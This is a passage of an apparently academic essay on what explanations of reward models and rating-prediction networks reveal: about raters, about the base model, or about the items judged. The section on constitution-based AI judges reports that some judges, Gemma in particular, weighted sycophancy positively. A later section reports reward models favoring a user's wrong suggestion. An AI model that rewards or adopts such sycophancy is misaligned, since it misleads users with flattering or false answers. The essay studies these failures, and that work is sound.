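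Peterson and colleagues state that the ratings have "no necessary correspondence" to the real attitudes or abilities of anyone in the pictures. They describe the ratings as reflecting biases and stereotypes that the raters share. This is hard to dispute because the faces are synthetic and don't belong to real people, so a model that predicts how trustworthy a face looks can't have learned anyone's actual trustworthiness from these data. *Deep tensor factorization models of first impressions* (2022), which added participants' demographic details and language-model representations, also presents its subject as biases in social perception.

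The regression also gives a direction in the space of 512 numbers, and moving a face along it should change the impression that the face makes. Peterson and colleagues tested this in 20 preregistered experiments with 1,000 new participants. Half of the experiments used synthetic faces and half used photographs of real people. In each experiment, participants rated three versions of 50 faces, with an attribute set to its average level, half a standard deviation above it, or half a standard deviation below it. Ratings rose with the setting in all but one of the 20 experiments, the one that tested familiarity in real faces.

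This is much better evidence about raters than a good fit alone. A model that had learned some quirk of the original ratings would not be expected to change new people's judgments. But the result doesn't identify which cue changed them. Raising a face's apparent smartness sometimes added glasses and sometimes changed the expression. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that a face might seem trustworthy because of its brow and jaw, or because of a hat and the lighting.

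The findings also depend on the faces and the people in the study, so an explanation of these models describes how that group responded to those faces. Ratings of dominance and trustworthiness correlated at −0.81, whereas earlier research typically found about −0.2. The researchers suspected that including children's faces had caused such differences, but restricting the age range did not explain this one. Most participants were White, and the researchers describe them as coming mainly from the United States.

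### Finding preferences in chatbot comparisons

There is no ready-made list of the cues raters respond to in chatbot answers, so an analyst who tests only for length or flattery may miss others. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these cues automatically and applied it to seven preference datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers.

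They start by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A feature might be positive when answer A uses more emojis, negative when answer B does, and zero when emojis don't distinguish them. The autoencoder's training data doesn't include which answer people chose.

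Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, Movva and colleagues discard the feature. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset. The correlation averaged 0.33 over all 32, so the descriptions are rough guides to what the features detect.

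Finally, a logistic regression relates each named feature to people's choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a baseline. The coefficient β measures how the feature relates to winning when length is held constant. This model resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it uses a describable difference between the answers instead of a difference in learned scores. Movva and colleagues also convert each β into a change in win rate. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-point higher win rate.

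The procedure separates measurable preferences, which are the ways the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict choices. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, the dataset can't be used to tell whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Raters may therefore care about a feature that is missing from an explanation.

Annotators with identical tastes would have appeared to care about different things in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, because the answers varied in different ways. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with a question at all. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four answers to each prompt after an instruction to express diverse values.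 Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they stressed social justice or offered practical steps.

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same data to see how much of people's choices the features account for. They used AUC, which measures how well predictions separate the pairs that A won from those that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, so the features miss most of what a reward model can predict about the HH-RLHF annotators.

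Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these choices and asked a language model whether the written reason mentioned any of the four features active in that pair of answers. The reasons mentioned at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Because the procedure that found the features never used the written reasons, this is some evidence that the features capture things annotators notice.

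The comparison is somewhat loose because the language model was told to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised an answer for discussing AI would match a feature defined as not discussing AI. Written reasons may also be a poor check if people describe their reasons badly. Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson to explain why more of the reasons didn't match, but the same research suggests that a match may only show that the features resemble what people believe about their choices.

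### The same feature in different datasets

If explanations describe raters, they should differ between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs of responses from each of several datasets. Responses that made flippant jokes instead of giving advice tended to win on Reddit and LMArena but lose in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was an advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it was the largest disadvantage among the compared features. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. The strongest pattern on LMArena was that users voted against refusals, which had a 31-point lower win rate. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests.

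Some preferences were more stable. Direct answers and structured formatting predicted choices across the datasets.

The conflicts could come from differences between the people behind each dataset, but those people also did different tasks. The Reddit data record upvotes on comments, so a joke may have beaten a piece of advice because many readers saw and upvoted it, without any of them comparing the two. LMArena users wrote their own prompts, and some wanted explicit fiction. A joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a conversation about abortion, and the same raters might have reversed their preferences on a different task. The explanation describes how a group of people chose in a particular setting, so developers who mix these datasets to train one reward model are combining settings as well as people. Annotators within a single dataset can also differ, as those in Community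 Alignment did over lists and paragraphs.

### An AI judge with written rules

Nobody has a full statement of the rules that human raters were supposed to follow. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges whose rules were fully written out. They gave the complete text of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its chatbot should behave, to three language models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They then asked each model to rank candidate answers by how well the answers followed the constitution.

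The researchers had used another model to turn the constitution into 329 criteria, and kept 89 that varied enough to be useful or that they needed for their experiments. Each judge scored the answers on these criteria. The researchers then applied policy capturing to the machine judges, using regression to find the weights that best predicted each judge's rankings. The regression used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists.

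One criterion was sycophancy. To score it, the researchers removed any sign of the user's opinion from the prompt, such as a remark that the user loved a poem, and generated a new answer. The original answer's sycophancy score was higher the further it had shifted from the new answer toward what the user wanted to hear. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

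Gemma's stated principles and fitted weights disagree, as Psychologist D's did. Explaining judges by their fitted weights was useful here because reading the constitution would have given no hint of the problem. All three judges had the same rules, so the rules can't account for the differences between their weights.

The weight is weaker evidence of what Gemma was responding to. Many of the 89 criteria overlap, so a positive weight might partly offset the weight on a related criterion, as in Hoffman's example of the useless cue. Gemma also scored the answers on the criteria itself, so a mistake about an answer could affect both the answer's score and its rank. The candidate answers also differed between judges, because each model wrote many of its own.

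Gaebler and colleagues then penalized sycophancy in the reward and fine-tuned the models on the answers that scored highest under the new reward. Afterward, all three models' ratings of the same text depended less on users' opinions, even for GPT-OSS, whose fitted weight was already negative. The experiment shows that adjusting the weight is useful, but not whether Gemma had been favoring sycophancy.

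Another of their experiments shows a risk in using a list of criteria to study raters. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name. The researchers altered the preference labels so that more of them, and eventually all, favored stereotypical recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots trained with them. Rewards built from the criteria passed on little of it, because the relevant criterion records only whether a person's gender affected the answer, not which gender benefited. This helps in training a fair chatbot, but an analyst who looked only at the weights to find out what the judges preferred could miss a bias present in every label.

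### Why answers about sustainability lost

One of Movva and colleagues' own results is the hardest to explain with this view. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than the answers they were compared with, after controlling for length. If this result describes the raters, it suggests that they dislike environmentalism, which is doubtful because 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left.

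Another explanation is that sustainability lost because it was irrelevant to what people had asked, as Movva and colleagues conclude. The pairs of answers suggest this. In one pair, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning answer recommended a classic tuxedo, and the losing answer said to put sustainability first and rent or buy secondhand. Another user wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy.

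Other results from the same dataset support them. Answers did better when they avoided emphasizing technology, community or money, and did worse when they offered spiritual reflections instead of practical details. Annotators seem to have rejected various themes that got in the way of an answer. The instruction to express diverse values probably introduced many of those themes. Sustainability could help an answer when it fit the request. One annotator, explaining the choice of an answer that recommended a restaurant in Barcelona, praised the restaurant's local and sustainable ingredients.

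The method was unlikely to discover this by itself. Its features come from the answers alone, so it can't directly tell whether the question called for a mention of sustainability. The regression also adjusts only for length. Answers with lectures about the environment probably tend to be less direct, and directness was worth 36 points in this dataset, so the sustainability figure may include some of the penalty for not answering the question.

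Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, because the size of the effect varied with annotators' politics and country. A better test would use prompts where sustainability is relevant, such as a request for help choosing a car, and vary only whether the answer discusses sustainability.

A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that the 34-point gap is still a fact about what these people chose, and that the mistake was to treat it as a fact about their values. On this defense, the explanation still describes the raters, but it is much less informative. It no longer supports predictions about what the same people would choose when the prompts change, which is what someone training a chatbot needs to know.

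Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's preferences, only that the features correlate with people's choices. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't a cause. For example, a reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to mark down sustainability in general, and then do so when a user asks how to reduce a household's emissions.

An experiment with the LMArena data shows that reward models learn such patterns from the labels. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of test.

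The reply is a good reason to look for these features before training a reward model, but it doesn't support the claim that they describe the raters. If a network can learn to penalize sustainability from the ratings of people who only wanted their questions answered, an explanation of its scores may describe the network accurately and still be wrong about the raters.

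## The view that an explanation describes the model

The training loss pushes a network toward the raters' choices only on the pairs in its training data. Its scores for everything else depend partly on the network. To see how, suppose that training changes only the last layer of a reward model. The base model converts each answer into a list of numbers h, and the last layer multiplies them by weights w and adds up the results, so r = w · h. Each training pair then changes the weights by

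η (1 − P) (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where P is the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice and η is a small constant. The raters determine which answer is the chosen one, but both lists of numbers come from the base model. So do the numbers for every new answer, and these determine how far anything learned from the training pairs carries over to it. Reward models built on two different base models could therefore fit the same choices equally well and disagree about a new answer. In practice, training usually adjusts the base model too, but it starts from whatever pretraining produced.

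On the view that an explanation describes the model, networks can fit the same ratings in such different ways that an explanation reports only how one network responds to answers. Claims about the raters then need their own evidence. Researchers can check for such differences by training different networks on the same ratings and comparing the explanations. Any differences can't come from the raters, because every network learned from the same people's choices.

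### Scoring every one-word answer

To compare reward models thoroughly, researchers would ideally score every possible answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for answers one token long, using a method called exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary, that language models read and write. The method gives a reward model one prompt, scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer, and ranks the results. The idea came from a programmer who had tested mathematical functions on all four billion numbers that a common computer format can represent.

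Because the search covers every token, the top-ranked token is certain to be the one-token answer that the model scores highest. The method can't handle answers much longer than one token, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows ten billion two-token answers.

The researchers applied it to ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in token rankings.

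### Values that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, checked whether this example was typical. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad human concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". They had ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

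Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The standardized differences (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. In both families, communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten top-scoring tokens, by 5 to 0 for Gemma-based models and 3.67 to 2.33 for Llama-based models.

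When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did. This makes it unlikely that Gemma-based models simply score words like "love" highly whatever the question. A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. The difference for words about care also reversed, but the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity had the same direction for both kinds of question. Those three differences may reflect how the models treat particular words more than anything like a value.

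The ten models came from several developers, so their training data and methods could have caused some of the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the pattern in the base models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it was present before any reward model was trained.

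They also expressed the difference between the two base models as a reward. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, the chatbot that does best satisfies

π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. Used directly, this formula exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would produce. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama gets a log ratio of 6.9. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models.

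Under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally widened with model size.

### The same preference data on different base models

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the same Gemma and Llama models and used identical training settings and preference pairs. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. Every 1,000 steps, they saved the network and repeated the exhaustive token search.

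In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, but it did not close. With 16 comparisons per step, it stopped narrowing before the networks had been through the whole dataset once. The preference data raised the Gemma-based model's scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors". It raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

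More data narrowed the final gap further, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming the difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, but that figure may not apply to other base models. In an exploratory extension with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, communion words ranked even higher than with Gemma. The gap did not shrink during the Skywork run, and Qwen still differed from both other models after training on about 100,000 comparisons.

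The researchers also tested two publicly available reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These still showed a large gap. But their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its preferences, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few for an ordinary reward model.

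An analyst who had only the Gemma-based model might conclude that the annotators valued relationships over achievement, but would have reached a different conclusion about the same annotators with the Llama-based model. The part of the score that differs between the two models can't be information about the annotators.

It is less certain how far this extends to normal chatbot answers. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses, so raters' choices constrain a network unusually little on one-word answers. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, using a technique from research on jailbreaking (getting around a chatbot's safety training). These answers showed similar patterns, but most answers that people rate are much longer.

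The base model also seems to affect how a reward model scores answers to ordinary factual questions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three reward models that Skywork had trained with the same pipeline on different base models. For each reward model, the researchers selected questions where it scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, compared with 31% for the one based on a Llama of the same size and 43% for the one based on a much smaller Qwen. The comparison is only approximate because each model initially got different questions right.

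### Six networks that predict one set of ratings

The other kind of experiment starts with networks that predict the same ratings and compares explanations of their predictions. The study of image authenticity by Re Depaolini and Hasson is a detailed example. They used 1,367 AI-generated images, and the same 25 people rated each one for how natural or AI-generated it looked. Because all the images were AI-generated, the ratings measured how real they looked, and a network trained on those ratings could not have learned to recognize real photographs.

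Re Depaolini and Hasson left the pretrained weights of six image-recognition networks unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict ratings from its features. They repeated this ten times per architecture, each time with different random starting weights and a different split of the images into training and test sets. The best correlations between predicted and actual ratings were about 0.63, or 77% of the noise ceiling of 0.82.

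| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation with quality ratings | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality | Agreement between heatmaps from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
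| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The heatmaps in the table come from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal gradients to mark the regions that raise or lower a prediction. These maps were very similar across runs of the same architecture, but agreement between architectures was low to moderate. Maps made by masking patches of each image were nearly uncorrelated across architectures, except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35. Agreement across architectures was also low for a third method, which covers irregular segments of the image and fits a linear model to the results.

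Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded from these results that good predictions do not make an explanation identifiable. Several networks fit the ratings reasonably well, but each comes with a different map of which parts of an image matter. Choosing one map as the account of what people look at would require evidence from people.

Only the small network on top changed between runs, so a correlation of 0.99 within an architecture shows only that ten small networks used the same fixed features in much the same way. It doesn't show that the whole architecture would learn the same cues if retrained from scratch. Grad-CAM can also highlight features that are useful for almost any image task, which would make its maps stable for reasons unrelated to authenticity.

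For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, heatmaps were more consistent between runs for images that people had rated as more authentic. But consistent heatmaps did not reliably go with accurate predictions, so an analyst can't use a heatmap's stability to tell whether the network has predicted people's ratings correctly.

### Authenticity or image quality

The same 25 people also rated the quality of each image, and their average quality ratings correlated with their average authenticity ratings at 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by responding only to quality. To check for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson used a partial correlation. It removes from both the authenticity ratings and the network's predictions whatever a straight-line relationship with quality can account for, then correlates what is left. If A stands for the authenticity ratings, F for the predictions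 and Q for the quality ratings, the formula is

r(A, F | Q) = (r(A, F) − r(A, Q) · r(F, Q)) / √((1 − r(A, Q)²) · (1 − r(F, Q)²)).

The numerator of the partial correlation is the observed correlation minus the one that quality alone would produce. VGG19's predictions correlated with quality at 0.63, so quality alone would produce a correlation with authenticity of 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53. The observed correlation was 0.56, only 0.03 higher. For Barlow Twins, quality alone would produce 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.50, and the observed correlation was 0.62. Averaged over the ten runs, the partial correlation was 0.24 for Barlow Twins and 0.03 for VGG19. It was not significantly different from zero for either VGG network.

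EfficientNetB3 had the lowest correlation with the authenticity ratings, but it captured more of what was specific to authenticity than DenseNet161, which had the highest. A ranking by accuracy alone would have hidden this. Because quality ratings are noisy, removing them doesn't fully remove the effect of quality, so part of the remaining 0.15 to 0.24 may still reflect quality.

People themselves may judge authenticity by quality, and the figures give some support to this. The average ratings of authenticity and quality had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.76. If their errors were unrelated, the two averages could correlate at no more than √(0.67 × 0.76) = 0.71, apart from sampling error. The actual correlation was 0.84, which suggests that individual raters' impressions of an image influenced both ratings they gave it, as in a halo effect. The VGG networks' dependence on quality may therefore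 be a partly accurate description of the raters.

The explanation is still incomplete, since other networks predicted some of the variation in authenticity that quality did not explain. Raters must have agreed about something besides quality to make this possible. An explanation based on VGG19 would have missed this, and the analyst could not have detected the omission from VGG19's accuracy.

### A reward model with features built in

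Heatmaps and regressions approximate an already trained network. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead built the explanation into the reward model. Their model, SARM, computes its score from a list of features, so the features that explain the score are the ones used to calculate it.

They ran a Llama 3 base model on a large sample of web text and recorded the numbers in its middle layer at the end of each passage. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these numbers from a list of features 16 times as long. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the list has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for a given answer.

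Next, Zhang and colleagues discarded the upper half of the language model and attached the autoencoder's encoder to the middle layer. They kept the encoder fixed while they trained the layers below it and a new final layer on Skywork preference pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The score is a weighted sum,

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ,

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. Finally, GPT-4o read text that activated each feature and wrote a description. A feature described as covering calculations and programming had a weight of +0.0008, and one described as harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.0009. A weight has to be combined with the feature's activity to show its effect. A feature with a weight of +0.0008 and an activity of 100 would add 0.08 points to a score.

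This design did not make the model less accurate. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rank answers, while a conventional Skywork reward model with a Llama base scored 71.8. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

Changing a weight also changes the scores in a predictable way. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while scores for the other answers hardly changed. A SARM weight is better evidence of how this network calculates its scores than a regression coefficient is, because a coefficient can pick up the influence of a correlated feature.

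The explanation is less precise about the raters than about the model. The autoencoder learned its features from web text, before the network was trained on any preference data. The raters' choices then influenced the weights and the lower layers. If raters cared about something the autoencoder had no feature for, the network could represent it only by combining other features. A base model with different features might fit the same choices with different weights. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by contrast, the regression predicted people's choices directly, so its coefficients at least described an association in the human data.

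The names of the features are also uncertain. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations. One of the texts that activated it was the standard closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which has no ethical content. The feature might partly detect polite endings, in which case its positive weight would be poor evidence that the raters rewarded ethical reasoning. The sum would still account exactly for the score, whatever the features were called.

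### Traces of how the data were collected

A reward model can also learn facts about a dataset that have little to do with what people want from an answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They trained the same kind of reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset. Every preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. The researchers then calculated

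memorization = average P(correct choice) when trained on the pair − average P(correct choice) when not.

If a reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 90% after training on a pair and 40% without training on it, the memorization value for that pair is 0.5. A high value suggests that the rater's choice goes against what the model learned from everyone else. The researchers used a second network to find which properties of the pairs predicted these values.

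In PRISM, where answers came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two answers. The reward models never received this information, so they must have learned it from differences in the text. They consistently scored some language models' answers higher than others. When a rater had preferred an answer from a language model that usually scored poorly, the reward models had to memorize the exception, and their predictions were much worse for unseen pairs of this kind.

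The human raters and the reward models ranked the 21 language models similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. Some language models did produce answers that people liked more, so a language model's style is a useful clue to how people will judge its answers. But when a usually weak model writes a better answer, a rater can read the answer and choose it, while a reward model that responds to style will tend to score it too low. An explanation of that score would describe the reward model's reliance on style, even though that reliance came from real human preferences.

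Fein and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same thing in reward models that developers use. They estimated how much an answer resembled the style of each of ten language models by measuring how probable the answer was under that model compared with the others. They then correlated these estimates with the reward scores of 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, although each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that style was associated with about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. The analysis did not control for answer quality, so some of the association may exist because certain styles go with better answers.

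All of Community Alignment's answers came from one language model, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a clue. Verhoeven and colleagues found that, on this dataset, the reward models had trouble predicting the choices of people with no education beyond secondary school unless those choices were in the training data. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorized a trace of how the annotators were recruited.

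The data don't fully support that conclusion. The second round was meant to recruit people with less education and contained almost nobody else, so the two explanations are very hard to separate. Less educated annotators may have had different preferences, which would be a fact about the raters. The finding for PRISM is stronger because the dataset was designed to include variation between language models.

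Some features of the study could also have exaggerated memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although predictions for unseen pairs were best after one. Most of the results come from a base model with one billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with three billion gave similar results, but both models are much smaller than the leading reward models. The researchers note that their results are associations and do not establish what happens inside the networks.

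### More data, more networks and better features

Someone who thinks explanations describe raters can accept much of this evidence and argue that it comes from imperfect models. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed as training data increased. With enough comparisons of the right kind, any sufficiently flexible network, whatever its base model, should predict the share of raters who choose each answer. An explanation of such a network would describe the raters' choices.

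The argument is correct in the ideal case, but analysts have to explain networks trained on limited data. PRISM contains about 58,000 preference pairs, well below the 100,000 that Christian and colleagues found necessary for just two base models and two kinds of words. The content of the pairs also matters, since a million comparisons of computer code would contain little information about whether people prefer answers that emphasize freedom or love. Researchers can check whether there is enough data for a particular feature by training reward models on several base models and seeing whether their results for that feature agree.

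Combining networks may also make an explanation more accurate about the raters. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of their 60 networks, the correlation with the authenticity ratings rose to 0.73, or 89% of the ceiling. As with human judges, averaging reduces the networks' independent errors but not the errors they share.

The networks may share errors, for example because they learned from similar photographs during pretraining. Twenty of the 60 networks were VGGs, whose predictions followed quality, so some of the improvement may have come from predicting quality better. A more accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation, just as Dawes's linear models could outperform judges even when the models' weights were random. Covering patches of an image produced heatmaps for the combined network, but each took several hours to compute, and the study had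 no human data to check them against.

The strongest objection to the heatmap experiment is that two networks can highlight different pixels and still rely on the same cue, as people would name it. Both might lower an image's score because a hand looks wrong, while one map highlights the fingers and the other highlights the whole arm. Some cues, such as inconsistent lighting, may have no single location. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that asking people to mark the authentic-looking regions of an image assumes that the cues have a location. They also suggest that the masking maps may correlate weakly for a technical reason, since they assign a value to each pixel and are much less smooth than Grad-CAM's maps. Near-zero correlations between maps are therefore weak evidence that the networks rely on different cues.

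Networks trained on the same ratings can differ in ways that are easy to describe in words. Such descriptions make explanations easier to compare, but the explanations can still disagree. Partial correlations, computed without heatmaps, showed that the VGG networks followed image quality while others also captured something specific to authenticity. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models scored words for relationships and achievement differently. The Skywork models differed in how often they favored a user's wrong answer.

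A feature that affects scores in the same way across many base models is more likely to reflect something about the raters, but it could also reflect something about the answers. If every reward model gives higher scores to answers with worked examples, the raters may like worked examples for their own sake, or the answers that contain them may be more useful.

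## The view that an explanation describes the thing judged

Raters may favor answers with worked examples because worked examples help people. A person choosing between two answers has to infer helpfulness from signs such as length, structure, tone and perhaps a few familiar facts. People come to rely on such signs partly because those signs have often been accurate. On this view, an explanation of a model that predicts judgments can reveal something true about the items the model scores, because the features that change the score tend to indicate quality.

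Psychologists have had a framework for testing this kind of claim since the 1950s.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive things they can't observe directly, such as the real size or distance of an object. *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. The quality that someone is judging is on one side of the lens, and the judgment is on the other. The cues, or what the judge can observe, are between them.

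Cue validity is how strongly a cue indicates the quality being judged, and cue use is how strongly the judge responds to the cue. A person may rely heavily on a cue with no validity or ignore one with high validity. A regression on a reward model's scores estimates cue use at best.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists in 1955. Ten of them estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had taken a standard IQ test, so Hammond could measure both how much the psychologists relied on each feature and how well it predicted the test scores. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the test scores was 0.47.

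### The lens model equation

An equation from 1964 divides a judge's accuracy into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that the analyst fits two weighted sums of the same cues, one to the judgments and one to the actual quality. Then

r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²).

Here r is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the quality. Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues fitted to them, so it is high for a judge who follows a simple policy consistently. Re is the correlation between the quality and the weighted sum fitted to it, which measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the quality. G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the sum that best predicts the quality.

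C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It will be positive if the judge notices something informative that the analyst left off the list, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't express.

Suppose a rater watches short videos and judges how organized the speakers are. The analyst records two unrelated cues, the neatness of the speaker's clothes and how well the speaker keeps to the point, and puts every variable on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The rater goes only by clothes:

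judgment = 0.8 × clothes + noise.

The speakers' real level of organization follows a different formula:

organization = 0.18 × clothes + 0.24 × keeping to the point + everything the video doesn't show.

The rater's Rs is 0.8. Re is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3, because the video contains little information about how organized anyone is. G is 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6, because the rater has put all the weight on the weaker cue. If the leftovers have nothing to do with each other, C is 0 and accuracy is

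0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14.

An analyst could explain this rater almost perfectly by finding the correct weight on clothes, which would account for 64% of the variance in the ratings and leave only noise. The ratings would still account for just 2% of the variance in how organized people are. A network trained on many such ratings might remove the noise, but that would raise the accuracy only to 0.18.

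If neat clothes instead correlated with being organized at 0.9 and the other cue were useless, G would be 1, Re would be 0.9, and the same rater's accuracy would rise to 0.72. The regression on the ratings would give the same weight as before, and no analysis of the ratings, or of a network trained on them, could distinguish the two cases.

### How accurate people usually are

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. They had to leave out studies without data on the quality being judged. Accuracy averaged 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80 and C at 0.05. A year later they published a version with a slightly different set of tasks, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), which also describes accuracy as fairly high on average.

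These figures are the best general support for the view. When researchers can check people's judgments, they usually find that people weight the cues in roughly the right proportions. The true values may be higher, since measurement error lowers correlations. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for such errors in a smaller set of studies, which raised the components of the equation.

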